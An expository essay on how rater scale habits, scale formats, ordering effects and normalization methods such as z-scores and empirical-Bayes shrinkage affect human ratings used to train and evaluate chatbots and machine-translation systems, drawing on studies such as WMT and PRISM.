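The obvious anchor is a fixed set of AI responses that every participant rates, but it works only if people in all the countries judge those responses alike. Suppose people in countries V and W use a 0–100 scale identically, and both give 60 to a response that explains how vaccines work. A second response advises a user to ignore her parents' wishes about marriage, and it gets 70 in V and 40 in W. A developer who treats the second response as an anchor would take the 30-point gap as a sign that people in W give lower ratings in general. Adding 30 points to all of W's ratings would then erase the real disagreement about marriage and create a false one about the vaccine response,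 which would be rated 90 in W and 60 in V.

Using several responses as anchors would reveal a disagreement about one of them, as an invariance test would, but not a general dislike of chatbots. If people in W think less of every AI response, they rate all the anchors lower, and the correction removes the opinion that a consultation is meant to measure.

Anchors that differ in something countable should be safer. For example, a user could ask for five vegetarian recipes and receive five, three or none, and participants could rate how completely the chatbot met the request. People with different values can agree that three recipes are fewer than five, but they may still disagree about how serious the shortfall is. Participants' habits in rating completeness also may not carry over to rating how good a response is.

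For questions about people's own attitudes, a developer could copy King and colleagues' design more closely. A survey might describe Maria, who lets a chatbot plan her meals but asks a doctor before following its medical advice. Participants would rate how much Maria trusts AI, then rate their own trust with the same labels. They need to see the same degree of trust in Maria's behavior, whether or not they approve of it. They might not where doctors are scarce, because asking one there would suggest stronger distrust of the chatbot than it does elsewhere.

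The same approach could help with ratings of responses. Participants might read a vignette in which Maria finds an answer useful but needs one follow-up question to understand it, then say what score they would give that experience. This would measure how people turn a reaction into a number without requiring them to like the same answers. However, participants would have to imagine how much the follow-up annoyed her, and Deaton expects people to fill such gaps from their own lives.

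Correcting ratings by country would take far fewer questions per person than correcting them by individual. In Benjamin and colleagues' data, one person's answer to a calibration question typically differs from the average by roughly 20 points. If answers vary about as much in other countries, a random sample of 400 people would give a country's average answer to one question with a standard error of about 1 point. Two or three questions that include low and high cases could then show whether a country's ratings are shifted or stretched. More participants would reduce the random error, but not the bias from a question that people in one country understand differently.

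## Five points, three points or two: how scale format changes the trained model

Vignettes and calibration questions require extra survey time. Merging points on a scale, for example by treating "agree" and "strongly agree" as the same answer, is much easier. It removes much of the difference between people who readily choose the end points and people who avoid them, but it also removes real distinctions. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how merging changes a trained model.

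### One set of ratings, coded three ways

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five chatbot responses to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotyping, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. The responses came from a model without safety filtering.

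They then coded the toxicity ratings in three ways. The first kept all five points. The second merged the two kinds of agreement and the two kinds of disagreement, leaving "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". The third also dropped the neutral answers. They trained seven models on each coding with DPO, which learns from pairs of responses. The better-rated response in each pair became the preferred one, according to the supplement to the paper's extended version, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025).

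Two responses with the same rating have no winner, so merging scale points should reduce the number of usable pairs. In the table, two invented raters, G and H, judge the toxicity of five responses to one prompt identically on a 0–100 scale. G's cut points between labels are at 20, 40, 60 and 80. H has an extreme response style, with cut points at 35, 45, 55 and 65.

| Judged toxicity | G, five points | G, three points | G, two points | H, five points | H, three points | H, two points |
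|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Strongly agree | Agree | Agree | Strongly agree | Agree | Agree |
| 70 | Agree | Agree | Agree | Strongly agree | Agree | Agree |
| 57 | Neutral | Neutral | Dropped | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| 30 | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
| 10 | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
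| Usable pairs | 10 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

G contributes more pairs than H on the five-point scale but fewer on the two-point scale, because H rarely answers "neutral" and so loses fewer pairs when neutral answers are dropped. Merging scale points makes their labels more alike, but it also changes how much each person influences the model.

### What the finer scale gained

All three versions made the models less toxic. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored toxicity from 0 to 1, and the average score fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The five-point data therefore reduced toxicity about 22% more than the binary data. Ali and colleagues call the 0.017 difference between the five-point and three-point data marginal, although they report a p-value of 0.014 for both comparisons.

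Recoding the scale has a fairly large effect compared with who gave the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while models trained on five-point and binary data differed by 0.044.

The pairs don't record the size of the gap between two ratings, so the five-point data can help only by adding pairs or changing which pairs are included. Ali and colleagues gave each group the same number of ratings when they compared demographic groups, but they kept all the ratings in each version when they compared scales. The five-point models probably trained on more pairs, which alone could explain some of their advantage. Training on a random subset of the five-point pairs, the same size as the binary set, would show how much of the advantage comes from having more pairs.

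Most of the pairs also seem to compare ratings from different people. Each participant rated five responses drawn at random from the whole pool, which contained at most about five responses to any one prompt, so only about 2% of participants would have seen two responses to the same prompt. Individual offsets therefore don't cancel out, as they would if one person had rated both responses. If one rater answers "disagree" and a more extreme rater answers "strongly disagree", the second response wins even if both raters judged the responses equally toxic. Merging the two answers removes these false wins along with the real ones. Since the five-point models still became less toxic, the additional pairs probably added more information than error. This fits Wang and Shah's proof that scores from different reviewers can be informative when papers are assigned at random.

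Ali and colleagues also tried group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the rating values. It scores several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For positive qualities, they coded the five labels as 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, which makes the step from "neutral" to "agree" larger than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". GRPO then converts the rewards to z-scores within each group of responses, not within each person, so it doesn't correct for a rater's habits. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and DPO by 0.159. The two methods differ in too many ways to tell whether the coding caused GRPO's smaller reduction.

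### Limits of the evidence

A lower toxicity score does not necessarily mean a model has learned the raters' opinions more accurately. Models trained only on ratings of emotional awareness also became less toxic, by about 0.146, so part of the reduction probably comes from steering an unfiltered model toward any kind of response people like.

Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 responses and agreed with them 85% of the time on average. Errors that affect all three versions equally would not change the comparison between scales, but 50 responses are too few to rule out subtler errors. The human data are also limited, since each response had only 3.1 raters on average, and they disagreed in about 85% of cases. Using seven models does not make up for this, because they all learned from the same people's ratings.

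A separate test compared ways of handling disagreement between raters. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging by 0.229, majority vote by 0.158, and using only unanimous ratings by 0.039.

### No clear difference between the two countries

Ali and colleagues used an ordinal regression, which estimates the odds of giving a higher answer, to test whether country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity predicted the ratings. They found no statistically significant difference between Germany and the US on any of the five qualities. The odds of a higher toxicity answer in Germany were 0.93 times those in the US, and the largest gap was in helpfulness, at 0.86 times.

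The countries may still differ. The margin of error for toxicity extends to about 0.80, so the data can't rule out a gap nearly as large as the 0.82 between men and women. The regression also used the three-point coding, which had already removed any national difference in how often people chose "strongly". German participants read translated responses and labels, which could have hidden or created a difference.

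When Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, they mean an 18% reduction in odds. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of men would.

Acquiescence, a general habit of agreeing, does not explain these group differences well. Conservative participants gave higher ratings for sensitivity and emotional awareness than liberal participants did, and Black participants gave higher ratings for both than White participants did. Acquiescence would also have raised their ratings for toxicity and stereotyping, but those were not significantly higher.

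### Asking people on a shorter scale

Every participant answered on a five-point scale, so the experiment tested only the effect of recoding those answers. The extended version acknowledges that recoding may not preserve their meaning and recommends collecting ratings on each scale directly.

People who have only two options can't answer "neutral". G judged one response at 57 and would probably have called it toxic if forced to choose, which would have produced six usable pairs instead of four. But forced answers would be less reliable because they come from people who are nearly undecided. A three-point scale would probably move the cut points too. If people divide the range evenly, "agree" starts at 67 on a three-point scale but at 60 on a merged five-point scale, so a judgment of 63 is "neutral" on the first and "agree" on the second.

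The number of points also affects how extreme people appear. For someone who divides the range evenly, the two end labels cover 18% of it on an 11-point scale, 40% on a five-point scale, 67% on a three-point scale and all of it on a two-point scale. Researchers therefore can't compare the share of end-point answers between surveys with different numbers of points. Merging points has the same effect, so they have to measure extreme responding before merging.

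Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010), in *The effect of rating scale format on response styles*, tested different numbers of response categories and different labels in an online survey of 1,207 people. Ali and colleagues cite it as evidence that the format affects acquiescence, extreme responding and mistakes on reverse-worded statements.

Adding points to a scale does not eliminate extreme responding. The Psychonomic Society's *Survey says . . . let the participant decide* describes an experiment by Tanja Kutscher and Michael Eid, who randomly assigned more than 7,000 people in the US to rate their well-being on 4, 6 or 11 points. On each scale, 14–19% of people belonged to an extreme-responding group. When participants later answered the same questions again and chose a scale for each one, the share with an ordinary response style rose from 40–46% to 55–58%, but the extreme group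 also grew, to 23–30%. Kutscher and Eid recommend letting people choose. However, practice may explain part of the change, because everyone had already answered the questions once before choosing. A developer would also still have to convert answers from different scales.

### When ratings and choices disagree

Even on a fine scale, a person's ratings may not match the choice they would make directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings with direct choices, using responses from Alpaca-7B, a chatbot much weaker than today's. One group of 13 online workers rated each response separately from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 saw the responses in pairs and chose the better one or "equal".

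The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs. In 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2%, they produced opposite winners. Ties were more common with ratings, at 41% compared with 31%, partly because the workers gave many responses the top score of 7. A longer scale, such as the −10 to +10 scale in OpenAI's CoVal dataset, gives raters more room to separate good responses.

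Most of this conflict may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one worker's choice matched the combined choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same scoring, agreement between the two formats is 63%. The format probably does have some effect, because combining several people's answers in both formats should have reduced the noise. But changing the format would change one person's preference much less often than the widely quoted inconsistency figure of 60%.

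Noise can reverse a preference when two responses are close. If ratings of AI responses are as noisy as the answers in Benjamin and colleagues' survey, a response that someone truly prefers by 10 points out of 100 will get the lower rating about a third of the time. Bansal and colleagues similarly found smaller rating gaps in the pairs where the two formats conflicted.

People may also notice different qualities when they see two responses together. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, workers who compared the responses preferred a dense one because the alternative seemed dull, while those who rated each response separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. When workers rated responses side by side, their ratings still conflicted with the separate ratings in 58% of pairs. Seeing the alternative may therefore matter more than whether people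 answer with a number or a choice.

Averaging can reverse a group's preference even without noise. Suppose three people rate two responses for helpfulness:

| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Two of the three people prefer the first response, but the second has the higher average because person 3 uses more of the scale. Merging 4 with 5 turns the first two people's preferences into ties. That leaves only person 3's preference, so the second response also wins a count of individual preferences.

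Separating these causes requires many more raters per response. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 18,750 ratings from 1 to 5 and 12,500 choices between pairs for the Infinity-Chat dataset in *Artificial Hivemind*, with 25 people judging each item. This makes random error in the averages much smaller, so any remaining conflict between formats is more likely to be real. Jiang and colleagues note that people often prefer different answers to an open-ended question even when the answers have similar average ratings. Equal averages can therefore mean that everyone is indifferent or that people are sharply divided, and choices that also record how strongly people prefer one answer can distinguish the two.

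The evaluation format also affects which trained model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on ratings or choices from GPT-3.5-Turbo, then used each one to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. When people compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model, training on choices raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses separately, the gains were 4.3 points for choices and 5.0 for ratings. A developer who evaluated only with choices would therefore conclude that choices make much better training data, even though evaluating with ratings shows almost no difference.

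### How stable is a strong preference?

Some projects ask people which response they prefer and how strongly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used five options, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Participants compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without.

Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, with a rate of 74% for preferences they had first called "much better" and 59% for those they had called "slightly better". The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable and dropped them, which left 291 of the 673 preferences.

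The retest only weakly supports discarding more than half of the data. The 74% and 59% figures come from 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The slight preferences may also be more informative than 59% suggests, because the participant could switch to "about the same" as well as to the other response. If 18% of random answers were ties, as in the main data, random answers would match the original preference only about 41% of the time.

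Even strong preferences were far from perfectly stable, which limits how accurate any model can appear. The reward model trained on the remaining pairs predicted people's choices 72.8% of the time, about as often as people repeated their own strong preferences.

Dropping slight preferences also brings response styles back into data that was largely free of them, because extreme responding can affect whether people call a response "much" or "slightly" better. If two people compare the same 15 pairs and make the same choices, one may say "much better" 12 times and the other three times. The first person then has four times as much influence on the model. In a study across countries, the same rule would give more weight to countries where people readily choose the ends of a scale. A developer could reduce this imbalance, but not remove it, by keeping the slight preferences and giving them less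 weight.

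## Machine-translation evaluation: z-scores for every rater, and the effect of order

WMT, an annual machine-translation contest, shows how z-scores work when many people rate different material. Research groups submit systems, human annotators judge the translations, and the organizers rank the systems. From 2017, they based the official ranking on z-scores meant to remove differences between harsh and lenient annotators. This worked reasonably well until the organizers changed which translations each annotator saw.

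### From five points to a slider

Early contests asked annotators to rate each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy (how much of the original meaning it kept). Agreement was poor in the 2007 results cited by *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013). These results use kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa between different annotators was only 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy. Even when one person judged the same translation twice, kappa was only about 0.5.

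In 2008 the organizers began asking annotators to rank competing translations of the same sentence instead. Ranking removes the effect of an annotator's harshness, but it makes a system's results depend on which translations it is compared with. A system that often appeared beside human translations lost more often than one that appeared beside poor systems.

Graham and colleagues proposed returning to ratings, using a 100-point slider. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the fluency of 100 sentences at a time. Some sentences appeared twice, and some appeared again in a deliberately damaged version. A reliable worker should change their score much more for damaged sentences than for exact repeats, but only 13% of workers clearly did.

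They then converted each worker's scores to z-scores, because some of the remaining disagreement might come from workers who were harsher in general. After both steps, kappa between workers rose from 0.33 to 0.48 with two categories ("good" or "bad") and from 0.12 to 0.17 with five. These increases don't prove that the scores became more accurate, because the two-category kappa rose even further, to 0.51, when Graham and colleagues standardized everyone's scores, including those of careless workers. They advise caution in interpreting that result.

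The z-scores also moved one system from second place in the ranking to sixth. However, each system had fewer than 100 judgments, and the differences between most of the systems were small.

WMT tried the slider in 2016 and adopted it the next year. The organizers gave each task of 100 translations the same proportion from every system. A harsh annotator would then lower all systems' scores about equally, and every annotator's average would reflect a similar mix of good and bad translations, which the z-scores depended on.

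### When good translations make a rater look lenient

In 2019 WMT began showing annotators sentences in the context of a document, because a translation can look correct alone but be wrong in context. Each document in a task came from one system, and a task had room for only a few documents, so most tasks could no longer include every system. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) shows how this undermined the z-scores.

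Suppose raters C and D use the scale the same way. C happens to receive translations from system K and from professional translators. D receives translations from system J and from a very weak system.

| Rater | Source of translation | Scores | Z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | System K | 65, 75 | −1.34, −0.45 |
| C | Human translators | 85, 95 | +0.45, +1.34 |
| D | System J | 55, 65 | +0.63, +1.26 |
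| D | Very weak system | 25, 35 | −1.26, −0.63 |

K's average score is 70 and J's is 60. After z-scoring, K averages −0.89 and J averages +0.95, so J, the worse system, ranks higher. Z-scoring removed the effect of C's better material as if it were leniency. As with participants A and B in the first section, the ratings alone can't show whether C is lenient or saw better translations.

To find out how often this mattered, Knowles recalculated WMT rankings from 2018 to 2020, leaving out all ratings of the human translations. This can change how the remaining systems rank by z-score, but not by raw average, because a system's raw average depends only on its own scores. The z-score order changed in 18 of 25 rankings where annotators had rated sentences in context, and in 4 of 21 where they had rated isolated sentences. WMT also groups systems that are too close to separate statistically, and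 these groups changed in 12 of the 25 in-context rankings and 1 of the 21 isolated-sentence rankings.

Knowles also lowered the human translations' scores instead of removing them, which kept the amount of data the same. In the 2020 English–German contest, dividing those scores by 1.5 put the AFRL system significantly ahead of PROMT_NMT. Dividing them by 2 put PROMT_NMT significantly ahead, although neither system's own scores had changed. Knowles chose this case because it was dramatic, and many other changes were as small as two neighboring systems swapping places. Even small changes matter because researchers use the rankings to decide which automatic quality measures to trust.

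One of WMT's rating platforms made the problem worse by computing a new mean and standard deviation for each task, even when the same person completed several. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found that an annotator's raw scores and z-scores could then rank translations differently, with a rank correlation that was usually above 0.9 but fell as low as 0.76. Normalization preserves the order of one person's ratings only if the same formula applies to all of them.

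### Changing the assignment instead of the scores

The most direct solution is to give raters comparable material. In 2022, WMT tried to have annotators judge all systems on the same passages, so that no system got an easier set of documents. For six language pairs, it also gave every annotator the same calibration set of up to 100 sentences. Researchers can use the mean and standard deviation of each person's ratings on this set to standardize the rest of that person's ratings, just as they can use the calibration questions about circles and crime to adjust for each person's rating habits.

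A 100-sentence set takes up a larger share of the work when each person rates less. Based on the figures in Knowles and Lo, it would take up about 3% of the typical English–Chinese annotator's work, but 11% for English–Japanese, where most people rated far fewer sentences. A set that size would be impractical in a consultation where each participant rates only 10 or 20 responses.

The calibration sets also showed differences that z-scores can't remove. One English–Japanese annotator gave 98 of 100 scores within a few points of 33, 67 or 100, next to marks on the slider, while others spread their scores across the range. Z-scoring shifts and rescales the first annotator's scores but leaves them in the same clusters. Another annotator scored every sentence between 83 and 87, so z-scoring would turn a one-point difference into 1.3 standard deviations.

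Annotators also often disagreed about which translations were better. The median rank correlation between two English–Japanese annotators was only 0.25. An annotator's average score over 100 sentences can still show that they are lenient, but correcting for leniency won't make two annotators agree on individual sentences.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) directly compared ways of assigning translations to raters and normalizing their scores. The researchers collected nearly 140,000 ratings from 13 professional translators, who marked errors in English–German and English–Chinese translations. A formula turned the number and severity of the errors into scores. Three people had rated every translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by choosing different subsets of the ratings. They measured how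 often a repeated study kept the direction of every statistically significant difference found in the first.

Giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled this stability for English–German, compared with assigning translations without grouping. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents, helped less. Riley and colleagues also recommend giving raters equal workloads, although only the German data supported this. In the Chinese data, rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the rating.

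They recommend z-scores only weakly. The gains were usually modest when assignment was already grouped and balanced, and larger when it was not. Knowles, however, found that z-scores caused trouble under uneven assignment. The amount of material per rater probably explains the difference. Even in the smallest simulated studies, a rater judged about 40 translated documents, enough for the mix of systems to even out somewhat, whereas a WMT task contained only about 100 sentences. Stable rankings also aren't necessarily accurate, since a biased method can produce the same wrong ranking every time.

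For chatbots, the equivalent would be for each participant to rate every model's response to the same prompt. Knowles and Lo reject this design for translation because reading many versions of one sentence is tiring. The professional raters in Riley and colleagues' study managed it with up to 15 systems, but volunteers in a public consultation might not.

Since 2024, WMT has mainly used error span annotation (ESA) instead of the plain slider. Annotators highlight the errors in a translation before scoring it. This gives them a more concrete basis for the score, but they can still disagree about whether an error is minor or major. In its task description for automatic quality measures, WMT (2026) compares the measures' predictions with human "contrastive ESA scores", a name that suggests annotators now see competing translations together.

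### How one rating affects the next

Even when everyone rates the same material, earlier items can influence later ratings. In assimilation, a score moves toward the previous one, perhaps because the rater starts from that score. In a contrast effect, the score moves away from the previous one, so a decent response looks worse after an excellent one. Fatigue reduces a rater's attention as a session goes on, which would tend to make ratings noisier. A rater's standard can also drift, for example by gradually becoming stricter after many good responses.

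Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, measured the influence of the previous item with a regression:

score = constant + b₁ × previous score + b₂ × quality + noise

A positive b₁ indicates assimilation, while a negative b₁ indicates contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a run of identical answers to end. Mathur and colleagues applied the model to Spanish–English translations that at least 15 workers had rated on a 100-point slider, using the workers' average as the measure of quality. All the scores were already z-scores.

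Reliable workers showed slight assimilation, with a b₁ of 0.030, compared with 0.192 for workers who had failed the quality checks. Among reliable workers, b₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a task to 0.015 in the last third, probably because they had settled on how to use the scale.

Mathur and colleagues also found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one, or about 4.5 points for a worker whose scores have a standard deviation of 25. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order.

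The size of the effect is uncertain. The 0.18 gap doesn't adjust for the quality of the second translation, so it may partly reflect good translations that happened to follow other good ones. The regression adjusts for quality but probably understates the effect, because its measure of quality is the average rating from people who saw the same order, which already contains some of the bias.

The direction of the effect also varies by task. When workers had to decide which of two events happened first, choosing one answer lowered a reliable worker's odds of choosing it again by about 43%. For emotion ratings of news headlines, reliable workers showed no significant effect, perhaps because they rated several other emotions before returning to the same one. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* also found that people's judgments of whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language changed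 with the order in which they saw the tweets.

Mathur and colleagues expect rating order to have little effect on rankings of whole systems, since each system's translations appear at many random points in the sequence. Scores for individual translations remain biased, which is a bigger concern for reward models, which are trained on ratings of individual responses.

### Why z-scores leave drift in place

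A z-score subtracts one mean from all of a person's ratings, so it can't correct for a standard that changes as they rate. In the next table, someone rates four responses and becomes 10 points stricter halfway through. The second column shows the scores they would have given under their original standard.

| Response | By original standard | Actual score | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 60 | −0.45 |
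| Second | 80 | 80 | +1.34 |
| Third | 60 | 50 | −1.34 |
| Fourth | 80 | 70 | +0.45 |

The first and third responses are equally good but end up 0.89 standard deviations apart. The drift also widens the spread of the scores, so the good and bad responses are 1.79 standard deviations apart instead of the 2 they would be without it.

Computing z-scores separately for each half would fix this example, giving −1 and +1 in both. But if the last two responses really had been 10 points worse, the same calculation would erase that difference. WMT ran into this problem when it normalized each task separately. Shorter blocks remove more drift, but their averages depend more on which items they contain.

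Drift can also affect comparisons within one person. Converting ratings to pairs cancels an offset only if it is the same for both responses. If the person in the table would at first have rated two responses 75 and 80, but became 10 points stricter before rating the second, the scores would be 75 and 70, and the first would wrongly win the pair.

### Comparing the remedies

Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each person. This takes little effort and turns a shared bias into noise that shrinks as more people rate each response. It doesn't correct anyone's individual ratings, so it helps less when only one or two people see each response. Many of the older datasets randomized the order only once per task and showed everyone that same order.

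Repeated items can measure drift. If people score the same response lower near the end of a session than near the start, their standard has probably become stricter. Graham and colleagues placed 40 to 60 judgments between repeats to make them hard to remember. Even reliable workers' two scores for the same item differed by 9.5 points on average. An estimate of one person's drift from ten repeats would have a standard error of roughly 5 points, which is too large to correct that person's scores. Averaged over 100 people, the error would be about half a point, so repeats are much more useful for detecting drift in a whole group.

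Repeated items can also show the effect of context. Knowles and Lo found that annotators scored a translated sentence slightly lower the second time if they had seen a damaged version of the surrounding text in between.

Showing two responses side by side largely removes drift between them, because the rater judges both at nearly the same time. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) tested this with annotators who marked translation errors. They agreed with one another more when they saw two translations together than when they saw one at a time. They also marked errors 38.5% more consistently between the systems they compared directly and 19.5% more consistently for other systems. However, seeing two translations together encourages raters to judge each by contrast with the other. In Riley and colleagues' grouping, one person judges all the alternatives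 but sees each translation separately, so that person's standard can still change between them.

A developer can also add the previous score to the statistical model, as Mathur and colleagues did, and subtract its estimated effect. With a b₁ of 0.030, this would lower a score by only 0.06 standard deviations if the previous score was 2 standard deviations above average. The correction is easy to calculate, but one average coefficient won't fit raters who react in opposite ways. It also misses slow drift because it accounts for only the previous item. A second term for an item's position in the session can estimate average drift, provided the order is random. Otherwise the model can't distinguish a rater becoming stricter from later responses being worse.

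### QoNext: 54 chatbot responses in a session

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *QoNext*, applied z-scores to ratings of chatbot responses from a long task. More than 70 native speakers of Chinese or English completed up to four sessions, each with 54 question-and-answer pairs in random order. The responses varied in accuracy, conciseness, display speed, and the timing and length of pauses. Participants rated their overall impression, the content and the responsiveness from 1 to 5.

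Guo and colleagues converted the ratings to z-scores separately for each person and each of the three questions. They removed outliers and people whose rankings correlated below 0.5 with the group's average, a total of 594 ratings, equal to exactly 11 sessions. They then rescaled the z-scores to run from 1 to 5 and averaged them for each condition.

The z-scores have a sounder basis here than in WMT's document tasks, because the experiment varied quality deliberately and at random. If each response had an independent 50% chance of being accurate, the share of accurate responses in a session would typically differ from half by about 7 percentage points. If accuracy raised a rating by 2 points, that difference would move a person's average by only 0.14 points, or 0.07 over four sessions. Most of the difference between speakers of the same language would then come from the people themselves,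 though it could include real differences in satisfaction as well as rating habits.

The normalization can't remove drift within or between sessions, because the formula uses one mean for all of a person's ratings on a question. Someone who becomes impatient with slow responses by the fourth session will still have lower z-scores in that session. Random order should spread this drift across conditions, and with about 15 ratings per condition, much of it will average out. Comparing average ratings at the start and end of sessions would show whether participants as a group became stricter.

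The z-scores remove any difference in overall satisfaction between Chinese and English speakers, whatever its cause. The difference could come partly from the material. Guo and colleagues describe typical lengths of 300–400 characters in English and 650–750 in Chinese. A Chinese character usually carries more meaning than an English letter, so the Chinese responses were probably much longer and took more time to appear at the same speed. If the wait annoyed Chinese speakers, z-scoring would remove the effect on their ratings as if it were a habit of harsh scoring, just as it removed the effect of C's good translations as if it were leniency.

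Z-scores still show differences in priorities, such as when one group cares more about speed than accuracy. But a 4 on the rescaled 1–5 range doesn't show whether anyone was satisfied with a response, only how it compared with the others in the experiment, which included deliberately inaccurate and slow ones.

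## Calibrating a reward model to each rater

Z-scoring applies a person's own mean and standard deviation in full, whether they come from six ratings or 600. With only six, a person may look harsh by chance. Per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage (PEBS), which Raj published in June 2026, adjusts for each rater only as far as the amount of data justifies. Unlike z-scoring, it leaves the ratings unchanged and converts the scores of one shared reward model into the ratings that a particular person would probably give.

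### From a shared score to a personal rating

Raj trained a reward model on 21,474 preference pairs from 1,113 participants in PRISM, the 75-country dataset. The reward model picked the preferred response 64% of the time for people outside the training data. Raj then fitted the straight-line model of scale use for each of the 1,394 participants who gave at least six ratings, using the reward model's score as the judgment.

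Raj subtracts the average reward model score of the responses that the person rated from each score, so the fitted offset is the person's average rating. The slope is how many points the person's ratings rise when the reward model's score rises by one.

A line fitted to a few noisy ratings can be far off. The last step therefore pulls each person's offset and slope toward the average for all raters:

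calibrated value = ω × own value + (1 − ω) × average value

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across people, and V is the variance of the error in this person's estimate. If people differ a lot and the estimate is precise, the weight ω is close to 1 and the person's estimate barely changes. Fitted offsets vary more than true ones because each contains some error, so Raj estimates τ² by subtracting the average V from the variance of the fitted offsets. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes because the data from all the raters supply the starting assumption about each one.

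For PRISM offsets, τ² was 115.7, a standard deviation of nearly 11 points on the 100-point scale. A single rating was typically 23.5 points away from the common line, so V is 23.5² divided by the number of ratings. Suppose the average offset is 60, and three raters with 6, 49 and 144 ratings each have a fitted offset of 80. In Raj's data, the smallest number of ratings is 6, the average is about 49, and the largest is 144.

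| Number of ratings | V | Weight on own offset | Calibrated offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92.0 | 0.56 | 71.1 |
| 49 | 11.3 | 0.91 | 78.2 |
| 144 | 3.8 | 0.97 | 79.4 |

Slopes are harder to estimate because their V also depends on how much the reward model's scores varied among the responses the rater saw. For the PRISM rater with the least informative data, the weight on the rater's own slope was only about 0.2.

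### Gains and failures

With one line for everybody, the typical error in predicting a PRISM rating was 25.5 points. Giving each person a separate line lowered it to 23.7, and PEBS lowered it to 23.3, which is 8.58% below the error with a single line. The improvement is real but small, about 2 points out of 100.

Most of the reduction in error came from the offsets. Calibrating only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while calibrating only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. Calibrating the offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, because the gain comes from knowing how high a person's ratings usually are.

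In harder tests, the gain shrank to 7.55% when Raj predicted people's later ratings from their earlier ones, and to 5.88% when the test used conversations that were not used to fit the line. Ratings from the same conversation share a topic and often a chatbot, which probably makes them easier to predict from one another. In the test on new conversations, *P-GenRM* (2026), which groups users around typical profiles learned from the data, achieved a larger reduction than PEBS, at 8.13%, but it needs extra computation for each prediction.

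PEBS needs at least five ratings per person to beat the common line, while a separate line without shrinkage needs about 20. With around three ratings, PEBS did worse than the common line. In theory, shrinkage with the right τ² and V should never do worse on average, however few ratings there are, so the estimates of V are probably too low for these raters. This may be because three ratings from one conversation contain less information than three independent ones.

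Raj also tested the method on *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people in the US rated how harmful 150 prompts were, and the error fell by 9.66%. Results were much less stable on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses rated on five qualities, including coherence and verbosity. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated the five qualities as five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, PEBS cut the error on coherence by 42% when the underlying language model was Phi-3-medium, but raised it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The Llama and Yi reward models gave nearly the same score to every response, so there was little variation to fit a line to.

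This test involved no real differences between people, so it doesn't undermine the PRISM result, which held for all three reward models Raj tried. It does show that a developer should check PEBS on ratings held back from the fitting before relying on it.

PEBS also failed to help with MultiPref, where people stated preferences on a five-point scale. Raj's formula uses a small pilot to forecast the gain, and it was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four other datasets. For MultiPref it predicted an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. PEBS assumes that ratings scatter around a line in a bell curve, which poorly describes five ordered labels, the format many public consultations use.

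### Why calibration keeps the order of two responses

Raj proves that calibration can't change which of two responses PEBS predicts a person will prefer, as long as the person's slope is positive. If the reward model gives the responses scores r₁ and r₂, the difference between the predicted ratings is:

(offset + slope × r₁) − (offset + slope × r₂) = slope × (r₁ − r₂)

The offset cancels out when two scores are compared, and multiplying by a positive slope doesn't change which score is higher. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative calibrated slope. The model predicted 68.3% of preferences correctly in this test, both before and after calibration.

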